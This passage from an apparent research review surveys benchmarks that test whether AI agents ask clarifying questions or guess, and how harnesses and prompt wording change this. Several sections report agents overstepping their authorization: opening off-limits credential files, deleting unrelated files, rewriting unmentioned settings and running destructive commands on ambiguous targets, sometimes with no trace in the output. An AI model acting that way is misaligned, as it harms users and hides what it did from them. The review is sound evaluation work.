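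The writers checked that the first five pages of Google results didn't answer any of the questions. They also tried the questions on three models that could search but not ask for clarification, and revised any question that two or more models answered correctly.

With the option to ask questions, GPT-5 scored highest of the 17 models tested, at 13.7%. The paper compares this with a score of 71.5% when the prompt included all the user's information, but that score was from OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 itself scored 67.9% with full information and 9.5% with search alone, so being able to ask questions raised its score by about 4 points out of a possible 58. The gain was this small even though the prompt warned agents that their first understanding was probably incomplete and told them to identify all the missing information before answering.

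Raising the limit from 5 actions to 20 made little difference. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5 went from asking 1.1 questions per task to 1.9, and its accuracy rose from 14% to 20%. The researchers then accepted an answer only after the agent had asked a minimum number of questions. When GPT-5 had to ask eight, its accuracy rose from 20% to 40%. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only slightly, and GPT-4o-mini got worse.

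Deng and colleagues conclude that agents are overconfident and that the ability to ask is latent. The forced questions support this for GPT-5, although the doubling amounts to about ten more correct answers on a sample of 50. They don't support it for GPT-4o-mini, which already used 74% of its actions to ask questions and got 7% right, so its problem was asking poor questions rather than too few. Even GPT-5 remained far below its full-information score after eight questions, partly because yes-or-no replies carry so little information. A real user who heard the guess "baseball" would probably reply that the sport was played with a puck, instead of only saying no.

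The 2026 version of *InteractComp*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, still claims that interaction stagnated over 15 months while scores on BrowseComp rose sevenfold. That claim is based on models from 2025 or earlier. HiL-Bench's results suggest that models have since become much better at asking, at least in coding and database work, but nobody has yet shown the same improvement on questions like the one about Hornussen.

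### DiscoBench and the agents that kept searching

DiscoBench, a 2026 benchmark by Tao and colleagues, includes ambiguities that can come partway through a chain of searches. It has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, with a total of 463 ambiguities. One question starts from an award-winning game by the studio Pathea Games, moves to the game's predecessor and its publisher, and ends with a date in the history of another of the publisher's games. Pathea has two award-winning games, and an agent that picks the wrong one gets no sign of its mistake because it still finds a publisher at the next step.

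Other questions contain a mistake by the user, such as a reference to the "Land of Hajimi", a country that doesn't exist. If the agent asks, the user replies that they misremembered and meant the Land of Windmills, the Netherlands. Agents were generally better at catching such errors than at noticing that a description fitted two entities, because a false name tends to conflict with the search results, while a vague description matches the results too easily.

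The researchers sorted what agents did at 146 ambiguous points that nine models had all reached. "Heavy searching" means more than three searches at that point.

| What the agent did | Average success at that point |
|---|---|
| Guessed after three searches or fewer | 56.5% |
| Guessed after heavy searching | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |

For eight of the nine models, guessing after heavy searching succeeded less often than guessing early. Tao and colleagues infer that agents that keep searching have often noticed several candidates but fail to ask about them. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that the extra searches lowered success, because agents choose how long to search and presumably search longest where the evidence is most confusing. The difference averaged under 5 points and was 0.3 points for MiMo-v2.5-Pro.

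The advantage of asking is much larger, about 37 percentage points over early guessing, and it held for every model. A large effect is expected because the simulated user supplies a clue written to settle the ambiguity, though some of the advantage may also reflect which points the agents chose to ask about. The gap widens when a task has several ambiguous points. At these average rates, an agent would get three in a row right 18% of the time by guessing early and 81% of the time by asking.

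Agents are more likely to succeed by guessing in DiscoBench than in HiL-Bench. They often have only two or three candidates to choose from, and more than half of their guesses were right. The final score is therefore less reliable evidence that an agent asked, but the researchers also record the questions directly. DiscoBench also includes points where nothing is ambiguous, and counts a question there as an error.

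When the prompt didn't mention ambiguity, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the best final score, 43.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.8% on ambiguous questions and 81.0% on unambiguous ones. Instructing agents to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary raised the F1 score for detecting ambiguity from 45% to 65% across ten models, but raised final accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Gemini gained 12 points with this instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions and completed more of the intermediate steps, but its final accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%.

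## Experiments on missing permissions and limits

A missing limit differs from the gaps in the experiments so far because an agent can complete the task correctly without learning about it. Suppose the user who wants the report sent to the team would never allow the agent to open the personnel folder, but doesn't say so. The agent opens the folder to find out who is on the team, then sends the report to the right people. The user gets what they asked for, and nothing in the result shows that the agent opened the folder.

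An agent that doesn't know about a limit always has an obvious next step, so it has less reason to ask than an agent that doesn't know what to produce, which soon runs out of things to do. Researchers who study limits therefore need to score both completion (whether the agent did the work) and compliance (whether it stayed within the limits).

### Finished work that breaks the rules

*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, scores completion and compliance separately. Its 48 tasks include scheduling meetings, transcribing audio and setting permissions on folders. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the limits are ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran each of five models in each of four harnesses three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

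A program checks the agent's files and required steps to see whether it completed the task, and its action log to see whether it complied with the limits. A run succeeds only if it passes both checks. The limits are the same in all seven versions of a task, so an agent can break a limit that its request never mentions. Agents can ask questions, which the researchers record but nobody answers. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how much answers would have improved the results.

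| Version | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked | Success with answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
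| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Agents that weren't told the limits finished about as many tasks as agents with full information, but every finished run broke at least one limit, so success fell from 76.5% to zero. When goals were missing instead, most runs stayed within the limits but left the work undone, which a user would notice at once.

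A user who saw only the finished work would often not notice that the agent had broken a limit. In one task, the agent writes a report on a website's access logs. Across 12 runs in two harnesses, with either full information or ambiguous limits, DeepSeek-v4-Pro produced byte-for-byte identical reports, even though it had opened off-limits material in five of those runs.

### What answers would have gained

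The estimate in the last column leaves a run's result alone if the agent asked nothing. If the agent asked a question, the estimate replaces the result with the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the same task. An agent that succeeded in two of its three complete runs would get two thirds of a success. The overall gain is therefore

ask rate × (full-information success of the runs that asked − their actual success)

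With goals missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, and the difference in brackets is about 75.5 points. Their product, 24 points, raises success from 12.5% to 36.6%. With limits missing, the difference is almost as large (64.8 points), but agents asked in only 4.9% of runs, so the gain is 3.2 points. If they had asked in every run, the same formula would give a success rate of 76.5%. The estimate for missing limits is low because agents seldom asked, so it is weak evidence of whether answers about limits are useful.

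The estimate assumes that the reply supplies everything missing from the request, whatever the agent asked. An agent that asked only about the format of a date would count as having learned which files it must not open. The estimate also assumes that the run then goes like one with full information, and it ignores anything the agent did before asking. These assumptions are generous for limits. An agent that reads a password file and then asks whether it may do so has already broken the rule. But the estimate can include only questions that agents asked when nobody was there to reply, and agents might ask more if they had an ask tool and a user.

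Agents asked a question in fewer than a third of runs, even when the goal was missing. In one of these tasks, the request names an input file and lists what the agent must not do, but does not specify what to produce.

### How much the harness matters

In the six incomplete versions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses (Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw). All four harnesses ran the same models, so asking depends partly on the harness. NullClaw's agents asked more often than the others by 17 percentage points on incomplete tasks and by about 6 points when nothing was missing, so most of their additional questions came when something was missing.

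NullClaw accounts for nearly all of the variation between harnesses. When it is excluded, the models differ from each other more than the remaining harnesses do. NullClaw's effect also depends on the model. DeepSeek-v4-Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 10.5% of runs in NullClaw and 19.4% in OpenClaw. Switching harnesses to get more questions could therefore reduce the number of questions from some models.

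### Can an agent break a rule that nobody told it?

The zero in the table is open to the objection that an agent can't be blamed for breaking a rule it never received. The wording of the tasks strengthens this objection. In the complete version of a meeting-scheduling task, the request forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and the description of the tool that opens a packet warns that it exposes credentials. The missing-limit version omits both the ban and the warning. It also tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that "appears useful", so an agent that opens the packet is following this instruction.

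The guidelines for writing the missing-limit versions allow such prompts, so other tasks may contain them too. Agents break the limits in 95% of runs across 48 tasks and 20 combinations of model and harness. A rate that high is more likely to come from the prompts' wording than from recklessness.

The versions with ambiguous limits are a fairer test because the agent knows that a limit exists and has to judge where it lies. Their scheduling request tells the agent to decide whether it needs the readiness profile, and not to retrieve clearly secret material. Agents broke the limits in 53% of these runs and asked in 5.8%. They didn't have to break the limits to finish the work, since about 47% of the runs that finished it also complied. But the objection still partly applies, because the tool's description now presents the packet as something the agent needs for the final submission, and a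 careful human assistant might open it too. The low ask rate is better evidence of a fault than the broken limits, because an agent with conflicting signals about what it may open has good reason to check.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) ran a cleaner experiment, which removed the statement of what the agent may do without adding any encouragement. It used pairs of coding tasks that differed only in whether the request stated the authorized scope. Claude Code never exceeded that scope when it was stated, but did so in 17.1% of runs when it wasn't, for example by deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings the user hadn't mentioned. The increase was between 12 and 17 percentage points on every model compared. These tasks differ from *AM-Bench*'s, but 17% is probably closer than 95% to how often agents overstep when a user forgets to mention a limit.

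Blaming the agent for those 17% requires a standard for unstated rules. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) judges agents against the user's "effective mandate", which is what a reasonable user would think they had authorized. Few people would say that a request to fix a bug authorizes deleting the test that reveals it. The standard works well in such cases, but reasonable people disagree about milder ones.

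*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured this disagreement. Three computer-science students read 156 short scenarios and decided whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Their agreement on whether the agent should act was 0.543, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In 12 scenarios, the user had asked for less than the agent proposed to do, such as a review of the calendar when the agent proposed moving a meeting. In eight of them, the majority still said the agent should act. Benchmarks with one fixed list of forbidden actions therefore count as violations some runs that many users would accept.

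### Vague instructions in system administration

Destructive commands on live computer systems leave less room for such disagreement. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced UnderSpecBench in July. It has 69 kinds of task, such as deleting old branches of a project's code or restarting a service. Each is based on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool.

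The researchers wrote every task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the request stated the action (four levels), how precisely it identified the target (four levels), and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). The system and the correct action stayed the same in all 2,208 requests. The agents ran in autonomous mode with confirmation prompts switched off, and a program compared the system before and after each run. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required.

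| Harness and model | Correct action only | Overstepped | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but those figures count only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The effects of the wording are more informative than these rates, which are weak evidence about the best current agents because the models tested are small or a generation old.

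Agents did worst when the request was vague about its target. When the request named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within the authorized scope. When a reference such as "the old one" fitted several candidates, that share fell to 8.6%, and the share that exceeded the authorized scope rose from 31.4% to 87.0%. Agents usually picked a plausible candidate and went ahead. Vague descriptions of the action did less harm, because an agent can often infer the action when the target is clear.

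Raising the stakes barely changed how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system. This clearly departs from the value-of-information rule, under which a question is worth more when a wrong guess would do more harm. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 42.0% of low-stakes runs and 47.1% of high-stakes ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives the agent an obvious question, such as which branch the user means, while danger alone doesn't give it a missing fact to ask about. The same explanation would fit *AM-Bench*, where agents asked far more often about missing goals than missing limits. But an agent can ask for confirmation before deleting something from a live system even when no fact is missing.

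Ji and colleagues conclude that the tendency to ask depends mainly on the model. Haiku asked often in both of its harnesses, which supports this conclusion. Codex-5.1-mini fits less well, since it asked three times as often in its own harness as in OpenCode.

Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in its own harness, but it was no safer there, overstepping in about 32% of runs in both harnesses. It asked in many runs where it would otherwise have acted correctly or stopped without a question, so its rate of correct actions fell by 10 points. If a user had been there to reply, some of those runs would presumably have ended well, but in most of the dangerous runs the agent identified nothing to ask about.

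Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, turned 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. In one case, a user asks for help with a programming error, and the agent may read a forum but has no permission to post there in the user's name. The agent can contact a simulated user, who answers questions and refuses any forbidden action the agent proposes, but never mentions the limits unprompted.

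Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when it didn't. Some of this difference may reflect the tasks and models in which agents consulted the user, but a user who says no to a forbidden action should prevent at least some violations. As in UnderSpecBench, the stakes had little effect. On matched tasks, agents exceeded their authorization in 17.9% of runs where doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% where it wouldn't.

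### Approval that the user has asked for

Users can also say in advance when they want the agent to check with them. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with everyday tasks in nine simulated apps modelled on services such as Amazon, Gmail and Spotify. Of the 516 tasks, 102 require only the user's approval, 102 have an ambiguous request, and 102 have an impossible one. The other 210 combine these conditions.

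In one combined task, the user wants to return recent purchases but asks the agent to check with them before returning anything gift-wrapped. Two of the items are gift-wrapped. If the agent asks, the user decides to keep a pair of hiking socks and return a ukulele. Whether the agent asks therefore affects the outcome, unlike in τ-bench tasks where the customer would have agreed anyway.

The simulated user has a fixed list of questions and answers. If the agent asks about anything else, the user tells it to decide for itself or ask something different. To pass, an agent must ask every required question and leave the apps in the right state. Unnecessary questions don't lower the score, but Chen and colleagues report them separately.

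The best agent overall, using Claude Opus 4.7, passed 48.6% of all tasks and 60.8% of those that required only approval. Qwen 3.7 Max did best on the approval-only tasks, passing 67.7%. The researchers also ran GPT-5.5 with a user who refused to answer, and again with all the answers in its instructions.

| GPT-5.5 on tasks with | User refuses to answer | User answers | Answers given at the start |
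|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed | 22.6% | 58.8% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous request | 24.5% | 38.2% | 83.3% |

Asking recovered about two thirds of the possible gain on approval tasks and less than a quarter on ambiguous ones. GPT-5.5 asked 75% of the required questions about approval but only 51% of those about ambiguity. This is probably because the approval tasks specify when to ask. In the paper's examples, the user spells out the condition, as with the gift-wrapped items, although the paper describes these tasks as tests of whether an agent recognizes raised stakes. The agent's prompt also includes an instruction to ask for confirmation if a job would need substantial resources.

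The approval scores therefore measure how well agents follow an instruction to check, and are weak evidence that agents would notice an unstated need for permission. Some tasks do test whether the agent applies the condition correctly. In one, the user wants to buy a coffee maker, and the prices are in the range that needs no confirmation, so the agent should place the order without asking.

Pochampally found the same contrast between stated and unstated rules. With a written policy, three models decided correctly in at least 97% of cases, averaged over decisions to act and decisions to ask. In a test without a written policy, ten models first judged proposed actions, then received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out the tasks, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

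Part of this drop may be harmless. The second version didn't show the proposed action, so an agent could choose a milder one that needed no approval, such as moving a file to the trash instead of deleting it permanently. Even so, a test that only asks a model whether it would seek permission can greatly overestimate how often it does. When agents did stop to ask a simple permission question, a plain "yes" was enough for them to continue correctly 97.5% of the time, so these questions take the user little effort to answer.

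## Experiments that switch agents between autonomous and interactive modes

Researchers can test whether an agent is willing to ask clarifying questions by running it twice on the same task, once alone and once with a user. Several benchmarks do something like this, but "with a user" can mean that someone replies to the agent, that the agent gains a way to contact the user, that its instructions say how available the user is, or that the user leads the conversation. Each of these changes affects how often the agent asks, for a different reason.

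### Four changes that go by one name

| What changes | Example | What the ask rate then reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone replies | AM-Bench records questions that nobody answers | The agent's own tendency, as long as it doesn't know that it is alone |
| Whether the agent has a way to ask | LHAW adds an ask tool | Whether asking is possible without ending the run |
| What the agent reads about the user | A note says that the user is busy | The agent's view of the interruption, and its obedience to the note |
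| Who leads the conversation | The user in SWE-INTERACT reviews the work and lists faults | The user's habits as well as the agent's |

Suppose an agent is told to send "the report to the team" and doesn't know that nobody will answer its questions. Until it asks its first question, it sees exactly what it would see with a user present, so the share of runs with at least one question should be the same, apart from chance. The missing user affects only what happens afterwards, such as how many more questions the agent asks and whether the report reaches the right people.

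Without an ask tool, a low ask rate may only mean that the agent tends to finish the job rather than stop to ask a question. Adding the tool removes that problem but also hints that questions are expected, because people don't usually provide such a tool otherwise.

If the instructions say that the user is on a flight until tomorrow and the report is due tonight, a sensible agent might not ask. If the user reads every draft and volunteers corrections such as "wrong team", the agent gets the information without asking. A low ask rate would not be a fault in either case.

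### τ²-bench and the work of guiding a customer

Barres, Dong and colleagues published *τ²-Bench*, the successor to τ-bench, in June 2025. Its new tasks are set in a phone company's support department, where the customer has to do part of the work. The agent can look up an account or switch on roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode or reseat the SIM card. The simulated customer has 30 tools for a mock phone, half for reading its state and half for changing it.

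In one task, John Smith's phone shows "No Service" because it is in airplane mode and the SIM card is loose. With a customer present, the agent asks for his phone number, asks him to check the settings, and tells him to turn off airplane mode. When he reports that there is still no signal, the agent talks him through reseating the card. In the version without a user, which Sierra calls solo mode, the agent gets a ticket with his name, his number, the problem, and what would count as a solution. It also gets the customer's tools, so it turns off airplane mode and reseats the card itself.

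GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower with a customer than in solo mode, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks with a customer, which implies about 52% in solo mode. Both models date from April 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current agents.

The gap measures how hard it is to fix a phone through another person. It doesn't measure willingness to ask, because an agent that never spoke to the customer would solve almost nothing, and these agents solved a third of the tasks or more. Messages like "Please turn off airplane mode" are also instructions rather than clarifying questions. The simulated customer carries out one action at a time, so each step takes an exchange of messages that can go wrong. Agents did worse with a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing than with an office administrator who uses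 her phone every day, though the librarian was no more reluctant to answer questions about what she could see.

A third condition supports this reading. Barres and colleagues gave the agent the full list of steps, including the customer's, so it only had to guide the customer through them. Both models did better than in the ordinary version, and o4-mini improved more, so working out the solution was also part of the difficulty. Mistakes by the simulated customer account for little of the gap, since reviewers found errors serious enough to prevent success in 3 of 50 phone-support conversations.

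Removing the user lowers an agent's score in LHAW, because the agent lacks a fact it needs, but raises it in *τ²-Bench*, because the agent gains the customer's tools and a written summary of the problem. Neither difference in scores measures how many questions the agent chose to ask.

### Telling the agent how busy the user is

LHAW includes an experiment that changes only what the agent reads. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each of 100 shortened tasks from MCP-Atlas, with the same ask tool and a simulated user who always replied. They then repeated the runs with one of three notes added to the instructions:

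- The user is in a live session with the agent, waiting to answer questions so that the result is perfect. The note ends, "Do not guess."
- The user is working on other things but is available, and the agent should ask if it lacks necessary information.
- The user is very busy with high-stakes work. The agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, and should make reasonable assumptions about minor details.

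The table shows the number of questions in each set of 300 runs and the average score for partial progress, which was 39.3% when the agent had no user to ask.

| Note | Questions | Progress score | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| User waiting to help | 266 | 64.9% | 25.6 points |
| User available | 241 | 63.1% | 23.8 points |
| No note | 186 | 62.6% | 23.3 points |
| User busy | 124 | 56.0% | 16.7 points |

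Sonnet 4.5 asked more than twice as many questions when told that the user was waiting as when told that the user was busy. A single ask rate for the model would therefore be misleading, even with the tasks, the tool and the user's replies held constant.

The agent asked the waiting user 80 more questions than it asked with no note, but the score rose by only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 points per question. The 124 questions it asked the busy user raised the score by an average of 0.13 points each. By this measure, the agent already asked most of the useful questions without encouragement.

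It is less clear whether Sonnet 4.5 chose the right questions to drop. Pu and colleagues describe its sense of which questions are optional as quite strong, citing 0.99 questions per run when the missing detail was critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the detail was harmless and the user was busy. But that comparison changes both the task and the note. Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.6 points when it asked 62 fewer questions, or about 0.11 per question. It would have lost little if it had dropped only its least useful questions, but the ones it dropped were worth nearly as much on average as the ones it kept. These are separate sets of runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

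The notes also mix advice with facts about the user. "Do not guess" would probably produce more questions whether or not anyone was waiting, and an agent that makes assumptions about minor details for a busy user is following the note's advice. The experiment shows that instructions about interruptions strongly affect how often Sonnet 4.5 asks questions, but not how much it would infer from the bare fact that someone is in a meeting. A note without advice would test that.

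### A separate stage for questions

A developer can also set aside time for questions before the work begins. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The agent receives a log of 3,051 actions by the phone's fictional owner, Jordan Avery, and can ask a simulated Jordan questions. Each of the 130 requests leaves out details, and the researchers labelled every missing detail as one the agent can infer from the log or one it has to ask about. If Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the log but has to ask for the time and the number of guests.

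These labels can identify needless questions, which most of the experiments on modes can't do. A question counts as needless if it asks for information that is in the log, that is irrelevant to the task, or that the agent has already requested.

Agents asked few questions when they could choose when to ask. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 47.7% of the tasks correctly, but it obtained only 44% of the details it needed to ask about. The researchers read failed runs by two weaker models and found that agents missed questions in two ways. Sometimes the agent didn't treat the detail as something to decide. For example, one agent booking a round trip kept the app's pre-filled dates, although Jordan hadn't mentioned any dates. In other runs, the agent noticed that it had a decision to make but didn't ask. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking, then reasoned that it should guess instead.

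Ning and colleagues then added a stage in which the agent had to compare the request with the log, identify what it couldn't determine from the log, and ask about that before starting.

| Model | Question stage | Tasks completed correctly | Necessary details obtained | Requests that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% |
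| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% |

The percentages don't show how much the burden on the user grew. They are consistent with a total of 113 details that required a question. If that total is right, Sonnet 5 originally obtained 29 of them and made 19 needless requests. With the extra stage, it obtained 96 and made 130 needless requests, an average of one per task. It completed 19 more tasks correctly, with about six additional needless requests for each. For Qwen, the figure was between three and four. Users might accept that many needless requests when booking flights but not when ordering lunch.

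The needless questions barely changed Sonnet 5's score on details it could infer from the log, which was 74.2% without the question stage and 73.9% with it. With the stage, the agent asked about nearly everything it had to, but it also asked more questions it didn't need to.

Agents also asked fewer questions when the researchers gave them more of Jordan's history, and a larger share of those questions were necessary. But they missed more of the details that no history could supply. Qwen obtained 33.6% of these details with no history and 21.2% with the full history. A long record of someone's habits apparently makes a guess seem better founded than it is. If researchers give an agent the user's files in one mode but not the other, any difference in results may reflect the files as well as the mode.

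### Two ways to question the same user

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a user in both modes and varies how much freedom the model has. Each of its 600 database tasks begins with an ambiguous request. In one, a museum wants to rank its artifacts by their need for "urgent care". The user means a ranking by a vulnerability score, but the museum's documentation lacks the formula for that score, so the model has to ask what "urgent care" means and how to calculate the score.

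In the conversation mode, the model receives the documentation, may ask questions, and then writes its database query. The maximum number of questions is the number of ambiguities plus three, or about seven on an average task. If the query fails, the model gets one chance to correct it. In the agent mode, the model chooses freely among nine actions, such as reading documentation, running a test query, asking the user or submitting an answer. Each action uses up part of a budget, and asking and submitting use the most. In both modes, the model can see how many questions or how much budget it has left.

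The table shows the share of opening requests that each model completed.

| Model | Conversation mode | Agent mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.0% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.5% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 20.3% |
| o3-mini | 24.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 22.0% | 13.3% |

GPT-5 came last in the fixed conversation mode and first in the other mode. Huo and colleagues suspected that it could write the queries but communicated badly in the fixed conversation. To check, they gave it the question-and-answer histories from Qwen3 Coder and o3-mini and had it write only the query. Its success rate rose with either history, so it had been missing information it needed. The success rate doesn't show whether GPT-5 had asked too few questions or the wrong ones.

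The cause of GPT-5's improvement in the agent mode is even harder to identify. The agent can test its queries against the database, look at the data, and submit more than one answer if its budget allows. Any of these could help a model that programs well but asks poor questions. Across the seven models, asking and submitting together made up 61% of all actions, which Huo and colleagues interpret as a preference for trial and error over reading the documentation. All seven models are from 2025 or earlier, but the reversal is a good reason not to assume that a model will rank the same in different interactive modes.

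### Coding sessions that the user leads

In SWE-INTERACT, the user decides when most of the information arrives. Raghavendra and colleagues took 75 programming tasks and ran each one with complete instructions at the start, then again as a session with a simulated developer. They based the developer's manner on the "Expert Nitpicker", the most common type of user in a large collection of real coding sessions.

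Under the developer's instructions, an agent gains little by asking early. The developer doesn't want long interviews about requirements and answers many planning questions with "your call". If the agent asks several unrelated questions in one message, the developer answers one or tells it to slow down. The developer reveals most of the requirements one correction at a time, and only after the agent has submitted some code, so even an agent that asked excellent questions at the beginning would have to build something before it learned what the developer wanted.

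The researchers also tried a neutral user, who gives the requirements when the agent asks for them. In a published example, however, the neutral user gives the whole specification in the opening message. The table compares the share of tasks solved in each version. Claude Opus 4.7 played the demanding developer in these runs.

| Model | Complete instructions | Neutral user | Demanding user |
|---|---|---|---|
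| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

For the two strongest models, most of the loss appears even with the neutral user. GPT-5.5 lost 19 points with that user and only 4 more with the demanding one, so slow, piecemeal disclosure can't be the main reason for the fall. Something else must matter, perhaps that the user's version of the requirements leaves out details that the hidden tests check, or that the user approves work too soon. With 75 tasks, 4 points is three tasks, so the smaller gaps in the table may be noise. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with the neutral user than with complete instructions.

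An audit of 287 failed runs also suggests that reluctance to ask doesn't explain most failures. Only 14% of the causes that GPT-5.5 identified were misunderstandings or bad assumptions, the category that includes guessing instead of asking. About two thirds were bugs or forgotten requirements, and another 12% were requirements that the user never mentioned, which is a fault in the test.

The number of messages in these sessions depends as much on the user as on the agent. GPT-5.5 averaged 3.7 exchanges per task with the neutral user, 7.0 when Opus 4.7 played the demanding developer, and 12.9 when another copy of GPT-5.5 played that role. The agent uses the ask tool for everything it tells the user, including "I've committed the change", so many of these exchanges contain no question about the task.

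A user who leads the session can also correct the mistakes of an agent that asks no questions. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) describes a session in which the simulated user noticed that the agent had put code in the wrong file and left an unrelated change behind. The agent fixed both and solved the task. With a user who made only vague requests, the same agent fixed the original bug but rewrote so much else that ten previously passing tests failed. This was one task in a pilot of 11, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The paper also notes that breaking a task into steps could make it easier, in which case a user-led session would overstate the agent's ability.

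### Modes in products and developers' rules

Commercial coding agents combine these changes in ways that users may not notice. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, Claude Code and Codex with default settings seldom used their built-in question functions. Even when a user is present and the agent can ask questions, it may therefore behave much like an autonomous agent for most of the task.

Some harnesses automatically prompt the user for confirmation before running certain commands. These prompts protect the user, but they are not evidence that the model noticed a risk.

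OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Its first edition, from May 2024, survives in a copy titled *0509 model spec* and describes an "interactive" setting that is on by default and makes the model chatty and inclined to ask clarifying questions. A developer whose program will read the output can turn the setting off, and the model should then return only what was requested. Under that rule, a model that guesses in a run without a user is behaving as intended.

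By February 2025 the rule read "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It was a guideline, which OpenAI lets developers and users override. Clarifying questions suit interactive mode, where someone can answer them. In autonomous mode an agent can still state its assumptions, so that a person who reads them later can see what to check. SWE-INTERACT's hidden tests give no credit for stating assumptions, because they examine only the code.

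OpenAI's October 2025 edition connects asking questions to the harm a wrong guess could do. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent this, the edition says the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. This guidance is close to the value-of-information rule, and the agents in UnderSpecBench would have fallen short of it.

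### What a comparison has to hold fixed

A comparison can reveal a disposition to ask only if the agent gets the same task, with the same detail missing, and the same tools, files and budget in every condition. The comparisons in *τ²-Bench* and *BIRD-INTERACT* answer other questions well, but they don't isolate the decision to ask. In *τ²-Bench*, the agent without a user gains the customer's tools. In *BIRD-INTERACT*, the agent mode adds ways to explore and retry.

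The simulated user should also know the same facts and follow the same rules across conditions, and speak only when the agent asks a question. Otherwise the user may cause a change in the number of questions, as happened in SWE-INTERACT when a different model played the developer. Researchers should count questions directly and separate them from progress reports. They also need versions of the tasks with no missing information, to catch needless questions.

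LHAW's experiment with the busy user comes closest to this design. It would be better if the notes left out the advice about guessing and said only that the user is either at their desk or in meetings until five o'clock. If the agent dropped questions about harmless details when the user was in meetings but kept those about critical ones, it would be weighing the interruption against the value of the answer. If it dropped both equally, it would only be deferring to a busy person.

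In one condition, the prompt should not mention questions or whether a user is available, since most real requests mention neither. *AM-Bench* and Ambig-SWE showed that the harness and the wording of the prompt also affect how often agents ask, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison across several harnesses and wordings before attributing a habit of asking or guessing to the model.

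## Experiments that train agents to ask

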